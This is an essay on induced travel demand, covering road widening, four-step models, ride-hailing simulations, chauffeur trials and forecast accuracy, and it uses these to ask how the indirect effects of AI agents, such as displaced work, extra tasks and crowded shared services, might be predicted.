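# What forecasts of induced travel demand teach about predicting the indirect effects of AI agents

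## How cheaper travel changes the amount of travel, and why AI agents raise the same question

Induced demand is extra use of a service that occurs only because the service has become cheaper, quicker or easier. Transport planners have argued about it for most of a century, mainly over roads. When a highway agency widens a congested road, journeys get quicker, so people drive more, and the added traffic cancels some of the time saved. Induced traffic is the part of induced demand that appears as extra vehicle travel after a road improvement. Planners usually measure it in vehicle-kilometres, the total distance travelled by all vehicles in an area (American sources use vehicle miles travelled, or VMT).

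The earliest official example of induced traffic that Goodwin knows of comes from a 1938 survey, which he cites in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (2026), a paper for the British transport ministry. When the Great West Road in London opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. By the early 1970s, British textbooks taught engineers how to allow for this effect. In the late 1970s, however, the ministry decided that new roads brought no new traffic except in a few special cases. Its forecasters worked on that assumption until 1994, when SACTRA, a government advisory committee, rejected the practice. Goodwin, who sat on the committee, knows of no published evidence that justified it.

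### What a trip costs, and how people respond

Generalised cost is the total money, time and effort a user gives up for one use. British modellers take their formula from the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* (2024), which converts everything into minutes. For example, a bus journey might have a five-minute wait, a 20-minute ride and a £2 fare. Modellers often count waiting time double, so the wait counts as 10 minutes. If the passenger values time at 10 pence a minute, the fare adds another 20, for a generalised cost of 50 minutes. A bus lane that takes five minutes off the ride and a 50p fare cut would each reduce this to 45, so a model that uses this formula treats them as the same improvement. The department acknowledges that the formula leaves out reliability, which it thinks is probably the most important omission.

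Elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a one per cent change in cost or capacity. If a bus company raises fares by 10 per cent and loses 4 per cent of its passengers, the elasticity of ridership to fare is −0.4. An elasticity is hard to interpret without knowing what changed. Driving responds much less to a one per cent change in fuel prices than to the same change in journey time, because fuel is the smaller part of the generalised cost. The elasticity of traffic to road capacity is a separate quantity, and it is positive.

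Noland and Lem (2000), in *Induced Travel*, explain how British researchers used the effect of fuel prices on driving to estimate the effect of travel time. Earlier studies had put the elasticity of driving to fuel price between about −0.15 and −0.30. Suppose a driver spends 25 minutes a day driving, values each minute at 6 pence, and uses 50 pence of fuel. The time is worth 150 pence, three times as much as the fuel, so a one per cent cut in travel time should increase driving three times as much as a one per cent cut in the fuel price. The elasticity to travel time is then −0.45 to −0.90. Noland and Lem could not tell where the 25 minutes and the 50 pence came from. Petrol is cheaper in America, so time makes up more of the combined value of time and fuel, and they get elasticities of −0.56 in the short run and −1.18 in the long run. The calculation assumes that drivers respond to a minute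 of travel time exactly as they respond to its value in pence.

The response to cheaper travel also grows over time. Byett, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing induced road traffic demand in New Zealand*, expect people to change their route, time of travel or means of transport within about a year, while moving home and constructing new buildings take much longer. A thirty-year forecast that uses a short-run elasticity will therefore underestimate induced travel.

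### Moved trips and new trips

Substitution is use that moves to the new service from another one, as when a train journey replaces a flight. Some of the travel that follows a road improvement is substitution and some is new, but everyday cases can be hard to classify. In *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel*, Litman (2025) imagines a person who walks five blocks to the post office because traffic is bad, a shopper who decides that saving $5 across town is not worth the drive, and house-hunters who look farther out once a new highway brings more places within 40 minutes of downtown. If traffic eased, the walker and the shopper would drive too.

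Economists also distinguish between two sources of extra travel. Travel grows on the extensive margin when new people travel or people travel for new purposes, as when someone who never drove to the coast starts to. It grows on the intensive margin when existing users make the same kinds of trips more often, as when someone goes shopping twice a week instead of once.

Whether a trip counts as moved or extra depends on what travel a study covers. A commuter's switch from bus to car is a substitution if the study covers all travel, but induced traffic if it covers only cars. In an example from Byett and colleagues, somebody moves from Palmerston North to Auckland because a new road has made Auckland easier to live in. The move adds driving to Auckland and removes it from Palmerston North, but a model of Auckland alone counts only the increase. Definitions also differ. *Induced demand* (Stanley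 and Hensher, 2025) describes a generic approach that counts changes of route, destination and mode as induced, along with new trips. Litman uses "induced travel" only for increases in total mileage and calls the wider category "generated traffic". Two studies can therefore report different amounts of induced travel for the same changes in behaviour.

Substitution also has side effects, which are good if users of the old service were paying less than its full cost to society and bad if they were paying more. ATAP's *Step 7*, part of Australia's national guidelines for appraising transport projects, gives a freight example in which a rail upgrade moves 1,000 tonnes a year from road to rail. If road haulage costs its users $90 a tonne but costs society $100, the shift brings a benefit of $10,000 a year on top of whatever the rail users gain. If a fuel tax raises the users' cost to $105, the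 same shift brings a loss of $5,000 a year.

Widening a road can even leave it more congested than before, which Noland and Lem describe as the Downs–Thomson paradox. The wider road draws passengers off public transport. The operator, short of revenue, runs fewer services or raises fares, which pushes more people into cars. People who never wanted to drive are left with less frequent or more expensive public transport.

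### One road, worked through

Suppose a road carries 10,000 trips in the morning, and each trip takes

time = 10 + 20 × (trips ÷ capacity) minutes,

with trips and capacity both in units of 10,000. Capacity is 1 to begin with, so a trip takes 30 minutes: ten of driving that no widening can remove and twenty of congestion. Now the highway agency doubles the capacity.

A fixed-demand model assumes that total use stays the same whatever happens to cost. It therefore keeps the number of trips at 10,000 and predicts that congestion will halve, cutting the trip to 20 minutes.

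A variable-demand model lets the number of trips respond to travel time. If the elasticity of trips to travel time is −1, a 20-minute road would attract 15,000 trips. That many trips would raise the time to 25 minutes, at which only 12,000 people would travel, and 12,000 trips would take 22 minutes each. The swings shrink until the number of people willing to travel at the current time matches the number whose travel produces that time. With trips measured in tens of thousands, trips = 30 ÷ time and time = 10 + 10 × trips. Solving the resulting quadratic gives a time of about 23.0 minutes, with 30 per cent more trips than before. For an elasticity of −0.5, the first equation becomes trips = √(30 ÷ time), and travel time settles near 21.7 minutes with about 17 per cent more trips.

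| | Trips | Minutes per trip | Gain to the original trips (minutes) | Gain to the induced trips (minutes) | Total gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 10,000 | 30.0 | – | – | – |
| After, fixed demand | 10,000 | 20.0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| After, elasticity −0.5 | 11,750 | 21.7 | 82,500 | 7,200 | 89,700 |
| After, elasticity −1 | 13,030 | 23.0 | 69,700 | 10,600 | 80,300 |

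At an elasticity of −1, drivers in total spend the same 300,000 minutes on the road as before and use all the time saved for extra trips. Some researchers think people behave roughly like this over the long run. Litman cites work that estimates people travel about 75 minutes a day regardless of conditions, so they go farther when travel gets faster.

The widening attracts traffic only by saving drivers time. If the road had been empty and every trip had already taken ten minutes, a second carriageway would not have shortened any journeys or attracted more drivers. Byett and colleagues give forecasters the rule that extra lanes induce traffic only if they lower the cost of travel.

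### What the extra trips are worth

The last three columns of the table need explaining, because the induced travellers do gain. They chose to make the trip.

Goodwin traces the reasoning to Jules Dupuit, a French road and bridge engineer who in 1844 wanted to know when tolls make a road less useful to the public. We can rank all possible travellers by the most they would put up with to make the journey. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who would accept a journey of up to 20 minutes and whose journey takes 15, which leaves a surplus of 5 minutes. If the journey falls to 12 minutes, the surplus grows by 3 minutes.

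Existing travellers on the example road get the full saving, about 8.25 minutes each at an elasticity of −0.5. The induced travellers are harder, since they stayed at home when the trip took 30 minutes. Each of them has a limit somewhere between 21.7 and 30. Somebody with a limit of 29.9 gains nearly the whole 8.25 minutes; somebody with a limit of 21.8 gains next to nothing. If the limits spread evenly, the average gain is half the saving. This is the "rule of a half", and for old and new trips together it gives

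gain = ½ × (trips before + trips after) × (cost before − cost after).

In this example, the gain is ½ × (10,000 + 11,750) × 8.25, or about 89,700 minutes. Goodwin insists that the half does not arbitrarily downgrade induced travel, and the derivation supports him. It does assume that demand is a straight line. If elasticity is constant instead, demand is a curve and the rule overstates the gain, though only slightly for modest changes. The exact figure here is about 89,200 minutes. Stanley and Hensher point out that the rule covers diverted, longer and new trips, so an analyst can value users' gains without separating the three, although valuing costs to outsiders does require some separation.

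The newcomers also delay the original 10,000 travellers, who each lose about 1.75 minutes compared with the fixed-demand forecast. That is 17,500 minutes in total, while the newcomers gain 7,200. At an elasticity of −1, the original travellers lose 30,300 minutes and the newcomers gain 10,600. Each newcomer considers only their own journey and ignores the few seconds it adds to everyone else's. According to Goodwin, SACTRA's analysis found that the losses usually exceed the gains in this way, and pollution and noise add to the harm. The imbalance depends on congestion, because newcomers delay nobody on a road with room to spare. Train and bus operators mostly welcome induced demand, except where the vehicles are already full.

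So the fixed-demand forecast overstated the example road's benefit by more than a tenth at the lower elasticity and by about a quarter at the higher one.

### Growth that would have come anyway

Background growth is traffic growth that would have happened anyway, because of changes in income, population or habits. If a town gains 5,000 residents, for example, its roads fill up whether or not anyone widens them. In the Great West Road count, traffic on both roads kept rising after 1925, but it might have done so without the new one. Noland and Lem note that the older studies, which relied on traffic counts along a corridor, generally did not account for other causes of growth.

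Separating the two requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the road, service or technology. For a road that opened in 2025, it could be the traffic that the old road would have carried in 2035 had it stayed as it was. Nobody observes that traffic, so planners have to estimate it. British and New Zealand planners call their estimate the "do-minimum" case.

Suppose ten years of growth raise demand on the example road by a fifth, so that 12,000 people would make the trip if it still took 30 minutes, and the elasticity is still −0.5. Without the widening, the road would carry about 11,460 trips at 32.9 minutes each, because worse congestion would deter some people. With the widening, it would carry about 13,550 trips at 23.5 minutes each. A before-and-after comparison would show 3,550 extra trips, of which 1,460 are background growth and 2,090 are induced. Attributing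 the whole increase to the widening would overestimate induced traffic by 70 per cent, while attributing it all to population growth would miss the induced trips entirely.

In this example, a fixed-demand model is wrong about both the old road and the new one. It uses the same 12,000 trips for each, and predicts 34 minutes a trip on the old road and 22 on the new one. The forecast saving is therefore 12 minutes a trip, but the true saving is 9.4. The Department for Transport gives these two errors as its reason for wanting forecasts to use variable demand both with and without the scheme.

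The estimate also depends on whether induced travel is measured before or after outside growth is added. Noland and Lem measure it on the original demand and then add outside growth, which for this road gives 1,750 induced trips. Byett and colleagues compare the road with and without the improvement at the later date, which gives the 2,090. A planner needs the second method for 2035 because it compares two versions of the same year.

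Estimating what would have happened without a road depends partly on which changes we attribute to the road, and no data will settle that. Goodwin describes road schemes whose promoters say they will "unlock" new housing. The housing brings traffic, but the appraisal may leave that traffic out of its estimate of induced traffic because the local plan already called for the homes. Goodwin thinks this is inconsistent, and he seems right when the same promoters count the housing as a benefit of the road.

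### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps on its own. For example, an agent arranging a conference trip searches for flights, compares them with the user's diary, books one and files the expense claim. Like a road improvement, an agent changes the generalised cost of doing something. For the user, this cost includes the agent's fee, the time spent giving instructions and the effort of checking the result. If checking takes as long as the work used to, the generalised cost has not fallen and there is no reason to expect more of the work to be done, just as extra lanes on an empty road attract no extra traffic.

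When the cost does fall, the agent may have indirect effects, which are consequences beyond the task. It may change how people behave, displace other activity or crowd a shared resource.

Displaced activity is the counterpart of substitution. When a small firm has an agent draft the routine contracts it used to send to a local solicitor, the solicitor loses that work. If enough clients do the same, the solicitor may close the office, leaving people who still want to talk to a human in the same position as the bus passengers above.

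Extra activity, meaning tasks people would not have done without an AI agent, corresponds to induced travel demand. For example, a driver with a questionable parking fine would once have paid it because an appeal took an evening. With an agent, the appeal takes two minutes, so the driver appeals. This takes no business from a solicitor or clerk, because the driver would not have appealed without the agent.

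AI agents could crowd shared services much as extra trips congest roads. A scientific journal, for example, depends on a limited number of reviewers, who read submissions in their own time. If agents make papers quicker to write, authors submit more of them, and everyone waits longer for a decision, including authors who wrote their papers by hand. Each extra submission may benefit its author but harm the other authors more by delaying their reviews.

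The analogy has a weak point familiar to transport economists. The rule of a half needs a cost both before and after a change. A city's first light rail line has no earlier cost, and the Department for Transport warns that the formula fails in such cases. Some uses of agents are like widening an existing road, such as speeding up the drafting of contracts that people already drafted. Others are more like a first light rail line, because they have no close earlier equivalent.

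Transport researchers have looked for induced demand and substitution by running models and trials before a change and by comparing old forecasts with later traffic counts. They have also used natural experiments, which estimate an effect without a controlled trial by studying a change that the outcome did not cause. They have asked passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, and they have simulated what a city's traffic would have been without a new service. Some of these methods found the effects, but others could not have. A fixed-demand model, for example, assumes that the total amount of travel stays constant. Which methods detected these effects in transport, and can anyone use them to predict what AI agents will displace, add and crowd?

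## Models, simulations and trials run before a change arrives

A highway agency has to decide whether to build a road before anyone can drive on it, so it relies on a model. Most agencies use some version of the four-step model. Engineers had worked out its main features by the late 1960s. Whether it predicts induced traffic depends largely on what the modeller does after the fourth step.

### The four-step model

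The first step, trip generation, estimates how many trips begin and end in each zone of a region, usually from surveys of how often households travel, grouped by income and number of cars. Distribution then links the starting zones to the destinations, sending more trips to places that are large or close. Mode choice divides the trips between cars and public transport. Finally, in route assignment, the modeller assigns the car trips to roads and adjusts the routes until no driver could save time by switching. Modellers added a fifth step, the choice of when to travel, quite early in principle, but Goodwin notes that they have not always used it.

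Congestion enters at route assignment, because that is the only step where cars meet on particular roads. Suppose the residents of a suburb make 8,000 shopping trips a day, all by car. They can go to a small centre 5 km and 10 minutes away, or to one three times the size that is 20 km and 30 minutes away. A simple distribution rule gives each centre a share of trips proportional to its size divided by the square of the travel time, so 6,000 trips go to the near centre and 2,000 to the far one. The one-way total is 70,000 vehicle-kilometres.

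Now suppose a wider road cuts the longer journey to 20 minutes. The rule then assigns about 3,430 trips to the far centre. Suppose also that every 500 extra cars slow the journey by a minute. The modeller has to put the slower time back into the distribution step and repeat the calculation until the number of trips and the travel time are consistent, which happens at about 3,050 trips and 22.1 minutes. The total distance is now about 85,700 vehicle-kilometres, up 22 per cent, although the residents make the same number of shopping trips as before.

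A modeller who never goes back gets no rise, because the trip matrix, a table of how many trips go from each zone to every other, still has 2,000 shoppers bound for the far centre, and the drive still takes 20 minutes. Bonsall and Mackie (1989) explain that with a fixed matrix, travellers can respond only by changing route. British rules at the time required a fixed-matrix appraisal for every scheme, even the exceptional ones for which planners also tested other assumptions.

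A model that holds only the total number of trips fixed misses less of the induced travel. It would still predict the 22 per cent in the suburb, but it would miss the resident who starts shopping twice a week because the drive is easier, since trip generation in its original form did not respond to the time or money a trip took. American researchers have measured how much each step contributes by switching off steps in models of Sacramento, Salt Lake City and Chittenden County in Vermont and running the forecasts again.

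Assuming fixed demand can understate a road's benefits as well as overstate them. Bonsall and Mackie point out that it understates them when there is no congestion, because it leaves out what the additional travellers gain. If a new bridge with spare capacity cuts a journey from 30 minutes to 20 and raises the number of trips from 1,000 to 1,500, a fixed-demand appraisal counts 10,000 minutes saved. The rule of a half also counts half the time saving for each of the 500 new trips, which brings the total to 12,500 minutes.

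### How British officials dropped the effect and took it back

The British ministry that reported the Great West Road counts in 1938 continued to study generated traffic through its Road Research Laboratory in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the ministry's 1968 manual for rural roads, generated traffic often raised the total on large schemes 5 to 25 per cent above the normal forecast.

In the late 1970s, officials stopped calculating induced traffic for individual schemes, apart from a few such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin has not been able to find out exactly when they stopped or what reasons they gave. People have suggested to him that officials wanted simpler models, or a more persuasive case for roads they thought essential. The change accompanied COBA, the ministry's formal system of cost–benefit appraisal, but COBA allowed for induced traffic, so officials did not have to leave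 it out to use the software.

Objectors had little means of contesting the ministry's assumption. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the government's position that a road inquiry could not challenge the traffic forecasts, in effect because the forecasts were policy. Contrary evidence was accumulating, some of it from the Greater London Council. Travelwest's *Induced motor traffic* (2020) describes a before-and-after study that found a marked increase in traffic each time a road was built or substantially altered, both on the road itself and across the surrounding corridor. The ministry still kept its assumption in 1989, when it launched a much larger road programme based on the highest national traffic forecasts it had ever made.

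SACTRA began work on the question in 1992 and reported in March 1994. Because people can respond to a road in many ways, the committee used comparisons of traffic before and after road openings, studies of elasticities, surveys of drivers and transport professionals, and research on how much time people spend travelling, as well as models.

The government published the report that December with its own response, which Hansard (1994) records. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted that forecasters should take more account of changes in where and when people travel, particularly on congested networks, and that total traffic might rise by more than the usual methods allowed for. His department would re-examine every national scheme still in planning. But he held to the department's "long-standing view" that new roads do not generate many entirely new trips, and he thought the evidence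 too thin for any simple rule about how much of the time saved goes into more travel. Even if he was right about new trips, traffic could still rise, as it does in the suburb above, where driving increases by 22 per cent although nobody makes a new trip.

### Small errors in traffic, large errors in benefit

Researchers in this period tested road schemes in several kinds of model, including four-step models of Cardiff and Belfast, and looked at the benefits as well as the traffic. SACTRA called the matter one of "profound importance" for judging whether the road programme gave value for money. Mackie, quoted in Litman's report for the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, wrote in 1996 that quite small changes in traffic significantly affected a scheme's estimated benefits and had a proportionally greater effect on its net value.

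The reason is that delay grows much faster than traffic on a busy road. Take a road on which a trip lasts

time = 10 + 20 × (trips ÷ capacity)⁴ minutes.

At full capacity, the trip takes 30 minutes. Adding 10 per cent to the capacity cuts it to 23.7 minutes if traffic stays the same. If traffic turns out 3 per cent higher, the trip takes 25.4 minutes, and each driver saves 4.6 minutes instead of the forecast 6.3. Even counting what the new drivers gain, the total benefit is about 26 per cent lower than forecast.

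Subtracting the cost of the road magnifies the error again. Suppose the forecast benefit was £100 million, all of it from time savings, and the road costs £70 million. The error shrinks the expected net gain from £30 million to about £4 million. Anyone who later compared the traffic forecast with traffic counts would find it only 3 per cent out and might well call it good.

A quiet road has little delay to remove, so SACTRA's critique mattered most for cities and the trunk roads around them.

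### What an equilibrium leaves out

The four-step model solves for an equilibrium, the point at which travel times and demand agree. In the suburb that point is 3,050 trips, but the calculation doesn't show when traffic will reach it. The successive passes are steps in the arithmetic, not stages in the road filling up over time.

Goodwin argues that forecasters cannot use the model to work out when drivers will make each change, because its data describe how people in different circumstances travel at one moment. Forecasters often say that drivers change route first and destination later, which fits everyday experience. Follow-up studies usually find more induced traffic after five or ten years than after one, so an equilibrium forecast could be right about the long run without helping to predict traffic in the second year. Goodwin thinks it bizarre to forecast revenue without any gradual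 build-up of demand.

An equilibrium model also treats every response as reversible. If the lane is removed, the model returns all 8,000 shoppers to their old habits, even if some have since moved house. Goodwin notes that forecasters never give a statistical margin of error for the traffic on a road. They show uncertainty by rerunning the model with different incomes or fuel prices, which tests the inputs but not the equations.

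The model also has no step for some responses. Goodwin's list includes how households divide errands, whether people go to a shop or order a delivery, work done in moving vehicles, and where warehouses are located. He argues that the more responses a model omits, the more likely it is to underestimate induced traffic. When driving gets easier, people combine fewer errands and shop farther away, and firms serve a wider area from each depot. Most of the omitted responses add traffic in this way, so their effects do not cancel out. British forecasters still assume that road improvements induce no extra van or lorry traffic, which Goodwin considers untenable.

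*What Is the Difference between Induced Demand and Induced Traffic?* (McNally, 2020) defends the conventional model. McNally argues that most of what people call induced traffic consists of existing trips that have changed destination, mode, time or route, and that standard methods already deal with these changes. The number of trips people make has always been quite stable for a given income and type of household, so he would attribute most new trips in a growing region to growth. A wider road should produce new trips only where the time or expense of travel had been deterring people. He concedes that very few models can capture such trips, because doing so requires a trip-generation step that responds to travel times and a linked model of land use.

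The suburb example supports much of McNally's argument about what the model can do, since distribution alone accounted for the whole increase. But the increase appeared only because the modeller ran distribution again. Planetizen's *Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It* reports that in practice few of the models agencies use feed travel times back into distribution or generation, or into assumptions about where people and jobs locate. A model can include a distribution step and still produce a fixed-demand forecast if nobody reruns that step.

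McNally also identifies a bias in the baseline against which planners measure each proposal. They assume that population and travel will keep growing even if the road is not built. He thinks this is often implausible, because people and employers would react to the congestion.

### Taxi fleets with a fixed list of passengers

Some modellers studied ride-hailing using records of where and when people took taxis. In the 2010s the Senseable City Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used such records to work out which passengers could share a car without much delay. In 2014 the lab predicted that 40 per cent of New York's taxi fleet might become redundant, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

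Other MIT researchers went further. They developed an algorithm for pooling customers headed in similar directions, and Streetsblog's *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren't About to Solve City Traffic Problems* (2017) gives their headline result: ride-hailing services could replace 85 per cent of the city's taxis if up to ten passengers shared each vehicle. With ordinary four-seat cars, 3,000 vehicles could serve 98 per cent of taxi demand, at a cost to passengers of 2.3 extra minutes. That is about 22 per cent of the active fleet, according to Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo (2019), in *Does ride-hailing increase or decrease vehicle kilometers traveled (VKT)?*

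These simulations treated existing taxi trips as the whole of the demand. The economist Joe Cortright accepted the mathematics but objected that highway engineers had long made the same mistake. New York had long limited the number of licensed cabs, so the data covered only trips on a restricted and fairly expensive service. Streetsblog compares the roughly 360,000 daily taxi rides in Manhattan with about 2.8 million daily public transport trips to or from the borough. If one in eight of those trips moved to a cheap shared car, the demand for cars would roughly double.

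The laboratory's director, Carlo Ratti, later reached much the same conclusion. In September 2023, he and John Rossant, founder of the data-sharing platform CoMotion, wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that the research had been technically right but "had not taken into account changes in human behavior". Slashdot's *Uber Was Supposed to Help Traffic. It Didn't* reproduces the passage. Cheaper rides had drawn people away from buses, subways and walking. By the time the Chronicle article appeared, studies of actual ride-hailing had found more driving.

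There was a second gap between the simulations and the hopes people attached to them, because the number of vehicles is a poor guide to the amount of driving. Ten private cars that each make two 10 km trips a day cover 200 km. One robotaxi might make all 20 trips, but if it drives 3 km to reach each passenger, it covers 260 km, so traffic grows by 30 per cent even though the fleet is 90 per cent smaller. Ratti therefore does not contradict himself when he writes, in a later New York Times article quoted by MIT News, that self-driving could let cities run on "a small fraction of today's vehicles".

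A fixed list of passengers suits some questions. MIT's *Reducing Urban Congestion through Ride-Hailing* describes a study of how many extra cars five cities need when competing firms do not coordinate. Adding one more firm increased the number of vehicles by about 3 per cent in Manhattan, 8 per cent in Singapore and 67 per cent in Curitiba, a Brazilian city where passengers are more spread out. The researchers again used taxi trips to represent all ride-hailing demand, which is reasonable when comparing two ways of serving the same people. The comparison does not support Ratti's further claim that coordination could reduce traffic in cities worldwide, because shorter waits would also attract new riders.

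*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a similar exercise for San Francisco, with 1,700 simulated robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day. When the cars could not wait at the kerb between passengers, they drove 564,650 km a day, or about 8.3 km per trip. Letting them wait there reduced the distance. A city can use that result to write its parking rules, but not to predict how many people will want robotaxis.

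A researcher could simulate how quickly AI agents would process last year's appeals against parking fines. The result might be correct for those appeals but badly wrong about the tribunal's workload, because the simulation leaves out every driver who did not appeal last year.

### A model in which riders come from somewhere

Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo approached ride-hailing in Santiago, Chile, from the other end. They asked what happens to total driving when somebody takes one more ride, given what that person would otherwise have done. In simplified form,

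change in vehicle-kilometres = R − (share from taxis × T) − (share from cars × C) − (share from buses × B).

R is the distance a ride-hailing car drives per passenger, including empty running (distance driven with no passenger on board). T, C and B are the corresponding distances for a taxi, a private car and a bus. Riders who would otherwise have walked, cycled, taken the metro or stayed at home remove no road traffic, so they count only towards R on the right-hand side of the equation.

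A typical trip in the model is 6 km. Empty running adds about a third, and the car carries 1.55 passengers on average, so the distance driven per passenger, R, is about 5.2 km. A taxi covers about 7.1 km per passenger because it drives farther empty and carries slightly fewer people. About 41 per cent of riders would have taken a taxi, which saves 2.9 km averaged over all rides. On the same basis, the 12 per cent who would have used a car save 0.6 km, and the 27 per cent who would have taken a bus save only 0.1 km, because a bus carries dozens of people and one fewer makes little difference. After these savings, each ride adds an average of 1.7 km of traffic.

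Most of these inputs were uncertain, so Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each input a range, then ran the calculation 20,000 times, each time with a random value from every range. Driving increased in every run. They then changed the assumptions to see what would make driving fall.

| Assumption | Runs in which driving fell |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ride-hailing, about 1.55 passengers per car | 0% |
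| Riders switch from taxis, cars and buses at the rates of a higher-income group | 2.0% |
| A fifth of rides connect to the metro and replace a longer car trip | 0% |
| Both of these changes together | 4.5% |
| 2.0 passengers per car | 14.6% |
| 2.4 passengers per car | 50% |
| Pooled rides, 2.0 to 3.5 passengers per car | 48% |
| Pooled rides, 3 passengers per car | 70% |
| The same, with 25% more riders drawn from buses | 42% |

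Occupancy matters most, but the last two rows show why the MIT result is not conclusive even for shared cars. A pooled ride is slower and cheaper than a private one, so it competes more closely with the bus. When Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo allowed for this, equally full cars went from usually reducing traffic to usually increasing it.

The percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the model's inputs, so they are not the odds of less traffic in Santiago. One of those ranges also looks wrong. Observers in Santiago found that taxis were empty 45 to 58 per cent of the time. The model uses these figures as the ratio of empty to occupied distance, but a taxi that is empty half the time has a ratio of about one, not one half. Correcting this for both taxis and ride-hailing cars, with every other input at its middle value, lowers the average increase from 1.7 km to about 1.3 km per ride. A small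 share of the runs would then probably show a fall, but the main conclusion still holds.

However, the model also assumes that taxi and bus operators cut their services in proportion to the passengers they lose. If operators keep the same vehicles on the road, ride-hailing adds more traffic than the model predicts.

The model also needed information that a forecaster would not have had before Uber arrived. The shares of riders from taxis, cars and buses come from an online survey of people in Chile who were already using Uber in January 2017. The respondents were volunteers, mostly young. The model also does not predict how many rides people will take. Without data on that number, Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo could estimate only the effect of each ride, not the total for the city.

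### Lending people a chauffeur

Researchers found a way to study how people might use self-driving cars before the cars were on sale. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Mustapha Harb and colleagues described a trial in which they gave households a free chauffeur. Much like the owner of a self-driving car, a person with a chauffeur can work or rest on the way and can send the car on an errand without getting in.

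The trial followed 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area for three weeks. In the middle week each household had 60 hours of chauffeur time, and the weeks before and after served as the comparison. Vehicle travel rose by 83 per cent in the chauffeur week. People made more evening and long-distance trips, and the chauffeur drove alone for a substantial part of the distance.

Harb and another group of colleagues later ran a similar trial with 43 households around Sacramento. Vehicle travel rose by 60 per cent, and more than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur on board. Such trips are hard to find by other means. A survey of past travel contains none, and a four-step model starts from trips that people make, so the forecast would include an empty car collecting the shopping only if the modeller thought to add it.

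Neither percentage is a forecast for a city. The samples were small, and the households had volunteered for something new and free, whereas a self-driving car would cost money to buy. With only a week or two of chauffeur time, they also had reason to bring forward errands and outings that they would otherwise have spread over months. But the trials may also understate some effects, because a week is too short for anyone to move farther from work in response to an easier commute, and some people may hesitate to send a human driver on a late-night errand.

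Modelling studies give much lower figures for whole cities. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a review that combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95 per cent in vehicle miles. This need not conflict with the trial results, because every household in the trials had the service. If households responsible for a tenth of a region's driving increased theirs by 60 per cent, the regional total would rise by 6 per cent. But the review's average combines shared and private vehicles and partly reflects researchers' assumptions, so the similarity between the two numbers does not confirm either one.

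The trials also left out congestion. Forty-three households are too few to slow traffic in Sacramento, even when they all have chauffeurs. If most of the city had chauffeurs, the additional traffic would lengthen journeys, and some people would give up the extra trips. To account for this, a forecaster would have to put the households' response into a network model and run it until travel times and trips were consistent with each other, as with the shoppers in the suburb.

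## Road traffic forecasts checked against what happened

Once a road has opened, anyone with the forecast can check it against a traffic count. But highway agencies often lose their forecasts, and the staff who worked on a large project may have left by the time it opens. One American agency gave researchers about two dozen boxes of old paper records because its managers had told everyone to clean the office.

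### 1,291 road projects

The researchers who received those boxes put together the largest known collection of road forecasts and matching counts. It covers 1,291 projects in six American states, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and about 90 per cent of them opened in 2003 or later. For each project the researchers calculated

difference from forecast = (count − forecast) ÷ forecast × 100%.

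A road that carries 18,000 vehicles a day against a forecast of 20,000 scores −10 per cent. The researchers used the first year after opening for which they had a count, and adjusted the forecast to the same year. Their results therefore show how well forecasters predicted traffic soon after a road opened, and would miss induced traffic that takes ten years to build up.

Traffic was on average 5.6 per cent below forecast. High and low forecasts partly cancel out in that average, and the average miss regardless of direction was 17.3 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of projects ranged from 37.6 per cent below forecast to 36.9 per cent above.

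The researchers estimate that about 95 per cent of the forecasts were accurate enough for an engineer to choose the right number of lanes. The economic case for a road is more sensitive to forecast errors. On the busy road in the previous section, traffic only 3 per cent above forecast cut the benefit by about a quarter.

Most of the average shortfall came from the recession that began in 2008. The researchers had estimated that traffic falls by 3 per cent for each extra percentage point of unemployment. When they adjusted the counts for this, the average error moved from −5.6 to +1.3 per cent, but the spread did not shrink, so something other than the recession was causing the errors in individual forecasts.

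Traffic was slightly above forecast on projects that added capacity and below forecast on routine resurfacing projects. We would expect this difference if forecasters had left out some induced traffic, since a new surface gives drivers little reason to travel more. But the older projects in the collection were often major construction and the newer ones often resurfacing, so the difference may partly reflect when the roads opened. Traffic tended to exceed forecasts on projects that opened before 2003 and fall short on later ones, even among capacity projects alone. This pattern matches the trend in American driving per person, which grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, then levelled off and fell for a time.

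Forecasts from travel models were more accurate than extrapolations of past traffic counts. However, a 1981 British study of 44 projects had found no evidence that newer or more sophisticated methods did better than simple ones.

### Why railways and toll roads fall short

Older studies found different results for free roads. NCHRP's *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, from America's national highway research programme, summarises a review of 12 large samples, in which free roads mostly carried 3 to 11 per cent more traffic than forecast. Toll roads carried 23 per cent less than forecast in a worldwide sample, though only 3 per cent less in Norway, and railways carried 16 to 44 per cent fewer passengers.

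The free-road result has exceptions. In *Post-Construction Evaluation of Forecast Accuracy*, Parthasarathi and Levinson (2009) found that forecasts for Minnesota were generally too low, especially on freeways and other busy roads. But they cite a study of 78 stretches of interstate highway where forecasts made in 1968 and 1972 overestimated 1975 traffic by more than 20 per cent.

One explanation for the shortfall on railways and toll roads is optimism bias, the tendency of people close to a project to overestimate its benefits and underestimate its costs. In 1977 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed this to an "inside view", in which planners think through the details of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out. Some forecasters may also slant their figures on purpose. The modellers whom Parthasarathi and Levinson interviewed in Minnesota blamed forecast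 errors there on changes in society that the models could not predict, wrong assumptions about population and the economy, and planned roads that were never built. They did not think politics had played a big part.

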